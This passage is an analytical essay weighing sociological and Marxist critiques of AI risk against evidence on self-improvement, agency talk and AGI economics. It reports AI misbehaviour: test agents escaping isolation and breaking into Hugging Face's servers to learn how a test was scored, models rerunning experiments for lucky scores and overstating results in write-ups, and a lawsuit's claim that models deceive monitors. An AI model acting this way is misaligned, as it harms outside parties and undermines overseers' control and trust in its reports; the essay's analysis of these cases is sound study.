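Wittekindt directs his argument at recursive self-improvement, which Coxon had said scared him most. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) traces the idea to the mathematician I. J. Good. Good reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities could design an even better machine, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

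Whether there is an explosion depends on how long each round takes. If the first round takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, any number of rounds fits within two years (1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2). Physical limits would eventually end the process, but possibly only after AI had far surpassed human ability. If each round takes longer than the last, because researchers have already made the easy discoveries or can't get enough chips, AI keeps improving without an explosion.

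Wittekindt rules out an explosion because he thinks bottlenecks "strictly cap the pace" of progress. He points out that companies have improved their models mainly by using ten, a hundred or a thousand times more data and computing power, and that the models' abilities come from humanity's collective knowledge. The dependence on computing power is a serious reason to expect slower rounds. The dependence on human knowledge is a weaker reason, because human scientists also learn most of what they know from other people and still discover new things.

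*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) relies on the historical record instead. The paper, dated 30 November 2025, says that sixty years after Good there had been "exactly zero instances" of the process he described. It adds that people had devised every major new design, and that self-improvement experiments had levelled off after a cycle or two. El Louadi concludes that we should become more sceptical of a near-term catastrophe. He also calls the fear an ideological distraction, but that is a functional claim and needs separate evidence.

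Sixty years without an intelligence explosion are weaker evidence than he thinks. By Bayes' rule, evidence favours one theory over another only to the extent that it was more likely under that theory. Good predicted an explosion once machines could do research better than people. No machine could do that before 2025, so Good and his opponents would both have expected no explosion, and its absence hardly favours either.

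El Louadi's charts have problems too. One shows annual spending on AI research rising from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion while yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, fell from 16.1 points to 3.6. But scores can't exceed 100 percent, so the gains have to shrink as models approach that limit. Another chart shows progress as a smooth line with no sign of self-improvement, but El Louadi calculated that line from the growth in computing power, using a formula that relates computing power to performance. The line would have looked just as smooth if AI had begun to speed up its own development.

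### What AI could do by late 2026

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) summarises the best evidence for the sceptics, an experiment at the research group Epoch AI. The researchers gave two leading models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 3,000 hours of chip time each to invent a new way of training AI. They then compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. After adjusting for slower training, they found that Sol had achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved none of it. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance gave them a better score, and their write-ups made the results look better than they were.

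Newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't fully match it. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is "far from" automating AI research, but add that progress has been exceptionally fast. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a similar result from a later Epoch test, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

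However, AI can speed up research without being able to do all of it. In November, a second OpenAI report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents working alone completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that performance was very uneven, with the agents failing 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

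The evaluation group METR studied the effect on a whole company in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively credited AI with 80 percent of the acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power didn't explain the change. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

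That last finding is hard to reconcile with Wittekindt's cap, at least in the short run. But an explosion would take more than one doubling of the pace, because each later round would have to be faster again. Both sides can also be partly right, because "recursive self-improvement" has more than one meaning. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the term even for cases where people still do almost all the work, and in that sense Amodei was right that it had begun. Wittekindt means a runaway process, which had not begun, but his claim that it is impossible goes well beyond Epoch's results.

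Even if Wittekindt is right, part of the fear could still be justified. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) distinguish two routes to extinction. In the first, AI pursues goals that conflict with ours, and the usual argument for why we couldn't stop it relies on rapid self-improvement. In the second, people use AI to make something like a lethal new pathogen, which requires no self-improvement, so Wittekindt would need a different argument against it.

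### Why sociology cannot settle it

A critic may ask who produced the assessment instead of examining these details. Salvaggio notes that METR has close ties to the industry, that Anthropic commissioned the assessment, and that Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. These are good reasons to read the assessment closely, especially since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. But we can't infer from Anthropic's motives whether the true speed-up was 1.1 or 2.9. Suspicion about motives also doesn't easily explain METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

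Sociologists can still help to judge the forecasts. If Jedlička is right that the public will resist AI, some catastrophes are less likely than forecast. But that prediction is about what people will do with AI, and it doesn't settle what AI can do. Higgins (2026) said in *Hyster-AI* on 2 December that fears of uncontrollable AI "aren't based in actual reality". Anyone who makes that claim has to show that it is technically correct before explaining why so many people believe otherwise. Epoch plans to expand and repeat its experiment, so sceptics could say now what score would change their minds.

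## Is it fetishism to treat AI systems as agents?

AI researchers routinely say that a model "wants" something, "tries" to get it or "hides" what it is doing. Some Marxists think this language credits a machine with powers that belong to the people who build and use it. If so, it would be an example of what Geuss describes as mistaking a human product for a natural process. Marx called this kind of mistake fetishism, and his main example was the price of ordinary goods.

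### How a price comes to look like a property

A fetish, in the religious sense, is an object that worshippers believe has powers of its own. In *Capital*, Marx argued that people who live by buying and selling see goods in a similar way. The argument fills only a few pages of the first volume (1867). In *Marx's ‘Capital’, Philosophy and Political Economy*, Pilling (1980) regards it as part of the foundation of the whole theory, while noting that Marx gave it a separate section only from the second edition on.

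Producers in a market economy don't agree beforehand who will make what, and they come into contact only when they exchange their products. A weaver therefore learns from the price her cloth sells for whether anyone needed her work and how it compares with other people's. Once prices have been stable for a while, they seem to come from the goods themselves. Marx says that a ton of iron and two ounces of gold then appear equal in value as naturally as a pound of iron and a pound of gold appear equal in weight.

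Suppose the weaver spends ten hours on a length of cloth, a carpenter spends ten hours on a table, and each product sells for £10, ignoring the cost of yarn, wood and tools. Then other weavers install power looms and make the same cloth in five hours. They undercut her, and the price falls to £5. She still works ten hours and her cloth is as warm as ever, but she now needs two lengths to buy one table. This happened because other people changed how they work, but to her it looks as if the cloth itself has lost half its value, much as milk goes sour. In Marx's words, the producers' "own social action takes the form of the action of objects", and these objects rule them.

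The example assumes, as Marx did, that labour time governs prices. Most economists now reject that assumption, but fetishism doesn't depend on it. A price set by supply and demand still results from what many people own, make and want, and isn't a property of the cloth.

Someone who understands all this still has to pay the price. Marx compares the situation to the discovery of the gases that make up air, which left the atmosphere unchanged. He says that the relations between producers appear to them "as what they really are", because in a market people really do deal with one another through their goods. The appearance therefore lasts as long as the practice that produces it, and explanation alone cannot dispel it as it could a simple illusion. A medieval serf was oppressed but not puzzled by the arrangement, Marx says, because he knew exactly how much of his own labour went to his lord.

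### Lukács and reification

The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács extended this analysis from goods to the whole of modern life in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He used the term reification for treating relations between people, or the products of their actions, as independent things with their own laws. In a factory, managers split the work into timed operations, and the worker has to fit into a system that seems to run by itself. Lukács found the same pattern in government offices and courts. He quoted Max Weber, who compared the modern judge to a vending machine where people insert documents and fees at the top and collect a verdict at the bottom.

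People who live among such systems adopt what Lukács called a contemplative attitude. They try to predict what the system will do so they can profit from it or avoid being harmed by it, without considering that they might change it. A trader who bets on a crash has this attitude. A critic might say the same of a researcher who estimates the chance of human extinction and goes back to work, though the criticism doesn't apply to someone who makes the estimate to help reduce the risk.

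In a 1967 preface, Lukács admitted a serious fault in his own book. He had followed Hegel in confusing the making of objects, which people do in every society, with alienation, in which people's products come to dominate them. A finished bridge exists independently of its builders, and an engineer who treats it that way isn't reifying anything.

Fetishism is the mistake of treating a power that an object gets from social relations as if it belonged to the object itself. A gold coin can buy things only because other people accept it, so on a desert island it weighs the same but buys nothing. A bridge's ability to carry a load, by contrast, depends on its steel. If the bridge collapses, it may also matter that the contractor bought cheap steel and that the city cut inspections, but no change in property law would have held up the same bridge under the same load.

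Stories about rogue AI usually involve both sorts of power. If a program copies itself to another server, that is something the program does, whoever owns it. If it pays people to work for it, it relies on the power of money, which is social. (That power would still be real, since people would do the work.)

### Does talk of goals hide the company?

*What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) applies the idea of reification to the term "AI". It points out that people use the term for methods, individual models, finished applications, infrastructures and speculative future machines. Someone who talks about what "AI" will do treats all of these as a single agent and loses sight of the individuals and companies responsible. Luccioni and LaCroix criticize protesters as well as executives for this, because people who paint slogans against AI also treat it as one enemy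 with a will of its own.

Critics who call this fetishism are right about many everyday sentences. "AI will take your job" is close to textbook fetishism, because employers, not software, dismiss workers, using powers that come from the employment contract. The complaint is much weaker against a claim about what a particular model did in a particular test, when there is a record of it.

The argument in Seymour's Jacobin essay would apply even then. He describes a language model as a fixed function that runs when somebody uses it and doesn't actively persist over time. He argues that researchers who attribute goals to it are, at best, adopting the "intentional stance", the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires. For example, you can often predict a chess program's next move by assuming it wants to win, without reading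 its code.

Seymour accepts that such predictions can work, but he thinks the goal is then only a summary of what the model regularly does. The theory of rogue AI requires the goal to produce further goals, such as avoiding being switched off and acquiring resources. A summary can't do that, because it describes behavior without causing it.

If a model regularly behaves in a certain way, something in the model and its surroundings makes it do so, and a researcher who speaks of a goal may be referring to that. Seymour's own comparison with a thermostat illustrates this. When someone turns the dial up, the heating runs until the room is warmer, and if someone opens a window, it runs for longer. The dial setting is a cause, although the thermostat has no inner life. Dennett also used the thermostat, as about the simplest thing to which the intentional stance applies, and he saw no sharp line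 between it and the more complicated systems that we credit with beliefs.

New goals can also have an ordinary explanation. A route planner given a destination across a river will produce the intermediate goal of reaching a bridge, which nobody typed in, because it searches for steps that lead to the destination. To the extent that an AI system also selects steps by their expected results, it can arrive at intermediate goals that its developers never considered. Researchers have to find out by experiment how far, and how consistently, today's models do this.

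Seymour's point about persistence applies to a single run of a model. But developers turn models into agents by running them in a loop, with software that feeds back a record of what has happened so far, and often with files where the model can save notes. The model remains a fixed function while the record grows. Seymour could reply that people built the loop, which is true, but things people build can still fail in ways they didn't intend.

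His argument still has some force against the most ambitious version of the theory, in which a model has one hidden aim that it keeps from task to task and conceals until it is strong enough to act. A route planner can plan without such an aim, so a model's ability to plan is not by itself evidence that it has one.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored.

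People who worry about loss of control had been predicting this kind of event. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called it "a major warning shot". Some socialists agreed. Phillips (2026), in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk*, compared dismissing AI risk to misreading the fable of the boy who cried wolf, in which the wolf does eventually come. Phillips wanted the left to examine the evidence instead of assuming every warning is hype.

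The incident is strong evidence that agents can pursue a result by means their developers have forbidden, which requires no inner life. It is much weaker evidence for a hidden long-term aim, because the agents seem to have been pursuing a passing score on a test that people had set them.

The critics can point to those people. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, observed that OpenAI had told the models to hack, though not to break into another company. OpenAI also built the test environment and failed to keep the agents inside it. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* that Bonta calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from them. Wells (2026), in the *Wall Street Journal* report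 *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, quotes Bonta's statement to the press: "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines."

A critic of fetishism would make the same point. Yet Bonta's case relies on describing the machines as agents. In a passage Boone quotes from the lawsuit, Bonta accuses OpenAI of developing models that "cheat on tasks, conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and that the attack was therefore foreseeable. The law has long treated dogs in a similar way. An owner who knows that her dog bites is more likely to be liable when it bites someone, and calling the dog vicious does not excuse her.

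OpenAI's answer is closer to what the critics have in mind. A spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. That may well be true, but the word "challenge" makes the incident sound like a condition of the industry, when it followed from decisions about which models to train and how to test them. If every lab makes similar decisions, one should ask what the labs have in common.

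### Is capital the runaway agent?

Marxists can answer that people who imagine a superintelligence are often personifying capital, as Blix and Glimmer (2025) suspect in *Why We Fear AI*. They quote the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who suggested in an interview that "most fears about A.I. are best understood as fears about capitalism". If Blix and Glimmer are right, people who fear a machine that nobody can stop are right that something is out of control, but it is capital rather than AI.

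Marx described capital in terms that suit this reading. A weaver who sells cloth to buy bread can stop when she has the bread. A capitalist who spends £100 on yarn and wages and sells the cloth for £110 only has a larger sum to spend again, so the process has no natural end. In the fourth chapter of *Capital*, Marx calls value that moves through this cycle an "automatic subject", and he calls the capitalist capital personified. A particular capitalist may be happy to stop growing, but competitors who reinvest will undercut him, so he has to reinvest too or go out of business. Marx thought fetishism also affects how we see this process. Connexions' *Commodity fetishism* mentions his example of interest-bearing capital, which seems to grow by itself although the interest has to come from somebody's work.

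In a well-known thought experiment about runaway AI, an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips turns the whole Earth into them. Marx saw capital as much like this AI, but with profit as its goal.

But the resemblance is a problem for anyone who also accepts Seymour's argument. Capital has no mind, and its goal is a pattern in what many competing people do. If capital can still wreck the climate when hardly anyone wants that, then a mindless process can be destructive and very hard to stop, and a critic can't dismiss rogue AI merely because language models have no minds. The critic could reply that capital acts through people, who have goals, whereas a model has only its program. That difference is real, but the July attack went on for days without a person choosing each step.

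Chiang's remark is about where the fear of AI comes from, and a resemblance can't establish that. Capital and an AI with a single goal might look alike because they are dangerous in the same way. Showing that fear of AI stands in for fear of capitalism would require evidence that it follows people's experience of capitalism more closely than what they learn about AI. What they learn might include Good's argument for an intelligence explosion, which has no premise about markets.

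It is also doubtful that the danger would disappear with capitalism. The Soviet Union had no shareholders, yet its officials knew of a design fault in the Chernobyl reactors that nobody explained to the operators. A socialist government racing a rival could likewise run AI agents it didn't understand. Still, competition probably helps explain why companies take risks with AI. Bonta blames the July attack on a culture at OpenAI that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and a company that needs to outgrow its rivals has an obvious reason to develop such a culture. Capital would then be one cause of unsafe AI, but that wouldn't make the AI any less unsafe.

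Reid's *AI as Ideology* makes the more radical claim that AI is itself ideology. The French Marxist Louis Althusser defined ideology as a representation of people's imaginary relationship to their real conditions of existence. Reid argues that data is the form capital takes today and that AI is the process by which data produces more data, so that AI's output always conceals the conditions behind it. On this view, the AI domination of humanity that people fear has already happened.

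Reid's best example is that we would throw our phones away in horror if they gave off the smoke and poisonous waste of their manufacture. This is a fair use of Marx, because a clean new phone shows no trace of the people who mined its metals. But Reid also says that it doesn't matter whether a chatbot tells the truth, since its language is ideology either way. On that view, even a chatbot that accurately described the working conditions in those mines would be concealing them. It is hard to think of any output that could count against this theory. Reid also equates data with capital too quickly. A hospital's records are data, but they are capital only if somebody invests in them to make a profit. And if domination by AI means that we live in a world of data and commodities, Reid is no longer discussing whether AI systems could escape human control.

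### When it helps to call a machine an agent

People easily see agency in things. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a classic experiment in which people who watched a film of moving triangles and circles described pursuit, conflict and fear. Language models produce fluent sentences, which strengthens this tendency, so sounding like a person is poor evidence that a model has a person's motives.

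William James suggested a better test in 1890. Iron filings move towards a magnet, but if a card is in the way, they just press against it. If a wall separates Romeo from Juliet, he climbs it. Saying that Romeo wants Juliet is useful because it predicts what he will do when the usual way is blocked. The July agents pass this test. Many of them had tasks that were impossible as set, and they looked for other ways to get a passing score. "They were trying to pass" predicts this much better than "the software broke down". Adding that they resented their makers would not help predict anything METR observed.

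Freire and colleagues offer a suitable term, "agentic tool", for a system that pursues specified goals with some autonomy while people still set its objectives, limits and conditions of use. People's role is easy to overlook. The Decoder reported that after the July incident, METR urged companies to log similar incidents and investigate the "motives" behind the most serious, including how they arose from training and deployment. An investigator who follows that advice starts with what a model was trying to do and ends up asking what the company's staff did. Saying only that "the AI went rogue" explains very little and could excuse a company whatever its staff had done.

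If Marx was right that fetishistic appearances come from practices, better wording won't achieve much by itself. Companies let agents take thousands of steps that no person approves, so when something goes wrong, the relevant human decisions were made much earlier and are often recorded in confidential documents. Agents will keep looking like independent actors as long as companies run them this way, even if everyone stops saying that they "want" things. Companies could do more to correct this impression by publishing who approved each test and what those people knew at the time.

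## What does Marxist economics make of AGI?

Companies leave AI agents unsupervised partly because supervisors cost money. Marx thought that competition always pushes businesses to replace workers with machines, and that all profit comes from workers' labor. If he was right about both, a company that builds AGI is helping to eliminate the source of profit.

The argument depends on Marx's labour theory of value, and even Marxists who accept the theory disagree about what it implies for a machine that can do everything a worker can.

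### Where profit comes from

A business owner sees profit as revenue minus expenses and expects better machines to increase it. Cosmonaut's *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) concedes that Marx's claim looks absurd at first beside this common-sense view.

In *Capital Volume One*, Marx considers a machine that costs £1,000 and wears out in 1,000 days. It passes on £1 of its value to each day's product, so over its life it can't add more value than it cost. The first manufacturer to buy a better machine makes extra profit, but once rivals buy it too, the price of the product falls. Marx calls money spent on machines, buildings and materials constant capital (c), because its value reappears in the product unchanged.

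Money spent on wages is variable capital (v). In Marx's example, a worker adds three shillings of value in six hours, which covers his wage for the day. But his employer has hired him for the whole day, and he works twelve hours. In the last six he adds another three shillings, which the employer keeps as surplus value (s).

The rate of profit is this surplus divided by everything the employer has spent, or s/(c+v). The table assumes that workers spend half the day covering their wages and half producing surplus, so s equals v and the rate of surplus value is 100 percent.

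| Machines and materials (c) | Wages (v) | Surplus value (s) | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| £80 | £20 | £20 | 20% |
| £95 | £5 | £5 | 5% |
| £100 | £0 | £0 | 0% |

Marx uses the figures in the top row in *Capital Vol. III*, where he argues that the average rate of profit tends to fall as machines replace workers. Employers can counter the fall by cutting wages or lengthening the working day, but only within limits. The workers in the middle row add £10 of value altogether. Even if they worked for almost nothing, the surplus couldn't exceed £10 on a capital of about £95, a profit rate of roughly 10.5 percent.

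Cheaper machines can also benefit employers. If the price of AI chips halves, a company can buy twice as many without increasing its constant capital. Marx recognized that such influences can counteract the fall in the rate of profit, and he pointed out that total profit can grow even while the rate falls. In one of his examples, profit rises from two million to three million while the rate drops from 33⅓ to 16⅔ percent, because capital has tripled. Record profits at an AI company therefore don't refute his claim that the rate of profit tends to fall.

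Marxists disagree about this law, as Reading Capital's *The Law Itself* notes. Michael Heinrich, a German scholar of Marx, rejects it because nobody can show in advance that c will outgrow the increase in surplus value. The Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved in 1961 that if real wages stay the same, techniques that cut costs don't lower the general rate of profit. The bottom row doesn't depend on this dispute, because if only workers produce surplus value, there is no surplus value without workers.

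### Does only labour create value?

Marx had an answer to the obvious objection that a factory with no workers could still make money. Suppose the firms in the top and bottom rows of the table are the whole economy, and both use up their capital within the year. If goods sold at their values, the first firm would make a profit of £20 and the automated firm would make none, so investors would leave the automated firm. Marx thought this movement of investment would change prices until both firms earned the same return. Each would then make £10, and the automated firm's profit would come from the other firm's workers.

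In *Synthetic media and computational capitalism*, Berry (2025) describes a business that resembles the automated firm. People use software to generate endless ambient music, then collect payments from platforms such as Spotify by having bots stream it. Berry cites an estimate that artificial listening made up as much as 10 percent of all streams in 2021. He calls this automated value creation, but it looks more like redistribution. The platforms' money comes from human subscribers and from advertisers who want to reach them, so there would be none to collect if every listener were a bot.

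If competition redistributes surplus value as Marx says, the labour that goes into a product no longer determines its price, and the theory holds only for the economy as a whole. Marx claimed that total prices equal total values and that total profit equals total surplus value. In 1907 the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz pointed out that Marx had converted the values of firms' products into prices, but not the values of the machines and materials they bought. Once these are converted too, the two equalities can't in general both hold. Some Marxists restore them by valuing inputs at the prices firms paid when they bought them. Critics reply that the equalities then hold by definition and explain little.

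John Roemer, an economist sympathetic to Marx, raised a different problem in the 1980s. One can calculate how much steel goes into every product, directly and indirectly, just as Marx did with labour. In an economy that makes a profit, it takes less than a ton of steel to produce a ton of steel, so steel yields a surplus too. The arithmetic alone is therefore no reason to single out labour as the source of profit.

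The best Marxist reply is that human labour has unique causal powers, as Ian Wright argues in *Why Machines Don't Create Value* (Cosmonaut, 2021). Workers can work harder or longer, or invent a better way of doing the job, without costing their employer any more, and a ton of steel can't. The distinction is sensible, but it makes the theory depend on machines lacking these powers, and AGI would have them.

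A fully automated economy creates a further difficulty, which the Russian economist Vladimir Dmitriev noticed in 1898. If 100 robots wear out in a year and build 110 new ones in that time, their owner ends up with 10 percent more robots, and nobody has worked. For Marx, these new robots have no value, because no human labour went into them. Once the last machine that people built has worn out, both c and s are zero, and the rate of profit is zero divided by zero, so the theory gives no answer about whether the owner will keep getting richer.

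Marxists can reply that value is a relation between people who work for one another through the market, so an economy without wage workers isn't capitalist and the theory was never meant to cover it. That is fair, but then nobody can use the theory to reassure us that automating everything would ruin the owners.

G. A. Cohen, a Marxist philosopher, thought the charge of exploitation did not depend on the labour theory of value. Workers make the product, the capitalist takes part of it, and that is enough to ask whether the arrangement is just. On this view, a capitalist who used only robots would exploit nobody, but we could still object to one person owning all the robots.

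### The "Fragment on Machines"

Marx came closest to imagining such an economy in the *Grundrisse*, notebooks he wrote in 1857 and 1858. In the pages now known as *The Fragment on Machines*, he describes a factory where the machine has the skill and the worker stands beside it as a "watchman and regulator". Production there depends less on how many hours people work than on the state of science. Marx uses the English phrase "general intellect" for the social knowledge that people have built into machines.

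Marx thought automation would put capital in conflict with itself. Competition forces employers to reduce the labour in each product, yet their profit still comes from labour time, so capital keeps labour time as the "sole measure and source of wealth". If one technician watching machines makes as many shirts as a thousand tailors once did, her hours are almost useless as a measure of how well clothed people can be. Marx expected production for exchange to break down at this point, and he hoped everyone would have the time that machines freed.

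The problem in this argument is that labour time has stopped being a sensible measure of wealth, however high profits are. This makes it different from the argument about the falling rate of profit.

The pages people quote about AI are weaker authority than they seem. Marx never published them. They first appeared in Moscow in 1939, and the full *Grundrisse* came out in English only in 1973. In *On the origins of Marx's general intellect* (2019), the Italian philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli traces the phrase "general intellect" to William Thompson, a utopian socialist who feared that knowledge built into machines would be turned against workers. Paolo Virno, who helped revive the Fragment in 1990, joked that Marxists cite it the way the hero of a western quotes the Old Testament in a tight spot. Spence thinks the Fragment is mainly about fixed capital and calls it an odd work, out of step with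 the rest of Marx's thought.

Pasquinelli also argues that Marx had abandoned the prediction by the time he wrote *Capital*, because he had seen how machines could increase surplus value. If workers need four hours of an eight-hour day to cover their wages, and machines halve the cost of the goods those wages buy, the workers then need only two hours. The employer gets six hours of surplus instead of four, so capitalism continues.

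But this account only works while there are workers. It explains how capitalism survived the power loom and may explain how it will survive chatbots, but it can't explain how capitalism would survive AGI that replaced every worker. For that extreme case, the discarded notebook is more useful than the published book.

### Could AGI be a worker?

Capitalism might also survive without human workers if AGI itself counted as labour. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff take this possibility seriously in *Inhuman Power* (2019). If part of what a company spends on AGI belonged under v instead of c, the bottom row of the table would be wrong, and surplus value could continue.

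Khreiche, in *Book Review*, says that the chapter on AGI in *Inhuman Power* sets AGI against the background of a "human surplus species". According to the publisher's description of the book, AI on its current course is "an ultimate weapon for capital", and only a communist revolution can prevent it from making humanity obsolete or turning people into transhuman wage workers. This is almost the opposite of Marx's hope in the Fragment that machines would destroy capitalism.

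The ability to do human work might not be enough to make AGI a worker. For Marx, a wage worker owns her capacity to work and sells it for a limited time. A company that owns an AGI system pays for its chips and electricity, much as a slaveholder pays for food. Marxists have long disputed whether plantation slaves produced surplus value, and the same question applies to AGI.

*Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (Villarreal, 2023) puts more weight on what machines can do. It takes up what Villarreal calls Wright's "economic turing test", which a machine passes if it behaves like variable capital, for example by working harder at no extra cost or by inventing new techniques and putting them into practice. Villarreal thought no AI could do this in 2023, but guessed that "artificial universal machines" might by 2040. He also reports Wright's caveat that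 each generation of machines could make the last obsolete, so their power to create value might be temporary.

Villarreal expects these machines to drive down wages because they don't need sleep and run on electricity instead of food. Pompougnac (2026), in *AI and the Class Struggle*, doubts that mass automation will happen. He argues that employers keep making human labour cheaper than machines, and gives the example of the textile industry, which moved to barely automated factories in countries such as Bangladesh. This explains well why some old technology spreads slowly. But wages can't fall below what workers need to live on. If a person needs £10 a day to live and an AI system does the same job for £2, a pay cut won't save the job.

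Pasquinelli is more interested in how workers' knowledge gets into machines than in whether a machine could become a worker. In *The Eye of the Master* (2023), he starts from two ideas of Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century mathematician who designed early computers. Babbage thought that a new machine imitates an existing division of labour. He also saw that dividing a job lets an employer buy only the skill each part requires. Suppose a job takes eight hours, but only two of them need a craftsman at £30 an hour, and anyone can do the rest at £10 an hour. Hiring the craftsman for the whole job costs £240, while dividing the work costs £120. Each simple task is then easier to measure and to hand to a machine.

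In *The Automation of General Intelligence*, an excerpt from his book published in e-flux, Pasquinelli explains that Marx reversed Babbage's view by arguing that the organisation of work drives the development of machines. Pasquinelli applies this to AI, which he sees as codified collective labour. A language model can write a polite letter of complaint because millions of people have written letters. In *Vectors for Workers* (2026), he writes that the book relied mostly on this labour theory of automation, and he now tries to combine it with other theories.

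His account usefully corrects stories in which a few engineers create a mind from nothing, and it gives the people whose work trained the models a claim to some of the proceeds. But it is a poor guide to what AI will be able to do. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules, and beat the best existing chess program. People's labour went into its design and its chips, but its skill at chess wasn't a record of how people play.

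### What counts as "economically valuable work"?

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". OpenAI chose a test based on work that has a price rather than on reasoning or understanding, so a nanny's care for a child counts more clearly than a parent's. Marxists read the definition as a plan to replace wage labour, because if a system did most paid work better and more cheaply than people, employers would have little reason to keep most of their staff.

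The reading is sound as a prediction of what customers would do with AGI, but less secure as a claim about OpenAI's intentions. The definition only sets a threshold for what counts as AGI, and OpenAI promises in the same charter that AGI will benefit all of humanity. Marx's theory doesn't depend on OpenAI's intentions, because in it each employer cuts its wage bill in response to rivals cutting theirs, even if together they produce the outcome in the bottom row of the table.

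The Information, a technology news site, reported in December 2024 that OpenAI and Microsoft had also agreed on a financial definition of AGI, which OpenAI would meet once its systems could generate at least $100 billion in profits. If Marx was right, a company could earn that much only while many people elsewhere still worked for wages, because its profit would have to come from the surplus they produced.

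Employers want such machines to gain power over workers as well as to replace them. Dillow cites research on how CCTV and barcode scanners reduced the power of low-skilled workers by letting firms watch them more closely. An employer with AGI might gain power even over the staff it kept, since they would know how easily it could replace them.

The labour theory of value explains where profit comes from, so it can't establish whether AGI would escape human control or whether AI can be dangerous. A runaway train creates no surplus value, but it can still kill people. Wright says that equating machines with human labour serves the claims of capital and is therefore reactionary, and he gives a separate argument that it is incorrect.

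But Marxist economics does suggest one way that competition could lead companies to risk losing control of their AI agents. The watchman in Marx's factory is a wage worker too, so employing him adds to the company's costs. If one company pays ten people to check what its AI agents do and a rival pays one, the rival has lower costs, at least until something goes wrong. A company that would have to pay for an accident may decide that the nine extra checkers are worth their wages. It has much less reason to keep them if other people would bear the damage, or if the damage would be too large for any company to pay for.

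Wright's test also points to a conflict between usefulness and control. On his account, human labour is valuable partly because workers find methods their employer hadn't thought of. A machine that passed the test would do the same, so its owner couldn't know in advance everything it would try. Even if it accepted its owner's goals, it could do plenty of harm by pursuing them in unexpected ways.

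In 2023 Villarreal nonetheless argued that there wouldn't be an AI apocalypse. He thought the usual scenario requires a machine with a fixed, perfectly consistent goal. Language models, he argued, take their goals and even their identities from ordinary language, so people can change the models by talking to them. The agents that broke into Hugging Face's servers in July 2026 weaken this argument, because they worked in ordinary language and still used means their developers had forbidden.

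Villarreal argues that capable machines wouldn't necessarily replace us, because slaves and serfs could do their rulers' work too and rarely overthrew them. Institutions had shaped how they saw themselves, and he thinks developers can shape machines even more directly. But slaves did revolt, and Villarreal expects machines to copy themselves and work without sleep, which slaves couldn't do. He also conceded that AI might develop abilities beyond our control, and his more recent writing takes the risks of AGI seriously.

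His most useful suggestion is that employers would want to train such machines to be obedient and to know little about human life outside the firm. A machine like that might choose a production method that poisoned the local water supply because it had never learned what the water was for. Researchers could test this by training similar models with and without information about how their work affects people outside the firm, and comparing the methods they choose.

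## What must a functional explanation of AI safety show?

Competition may explain why AI companies take risks, but it doesn't explain why some of their employees warn the public about those risks. Critics who think the warnings help the companies often say this is why we hear so many of them, but the warnings could help the companies and still be common for other reasons.

In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Sociology 915 Interrogations #9* (2004), a set of student notes with comments by the sociologist Erik Olin Wright, a student mentions a cereal commercial that cited a study finding that children who eat breakfast do better at school. Wright replies that this is only a claim about what breakfast does. A functional explanation would say that children eat breakfast because it improves their schoolwork, which would be true only if the better schoolwork helped keep them eating it.

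The philosopher Harold Kincaid also separates two claims in a functional explanation, according to AcaWiki's summary of his paper *Assessing Functional Explanations in the Social Sciences*. The first is that a practice has certain effects, and the second is that it exists in order to promote them. Critics complain that social scientists who offer such explanations rarely identify a mechanism by which the practice persists.

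### Cohen's consequence laws

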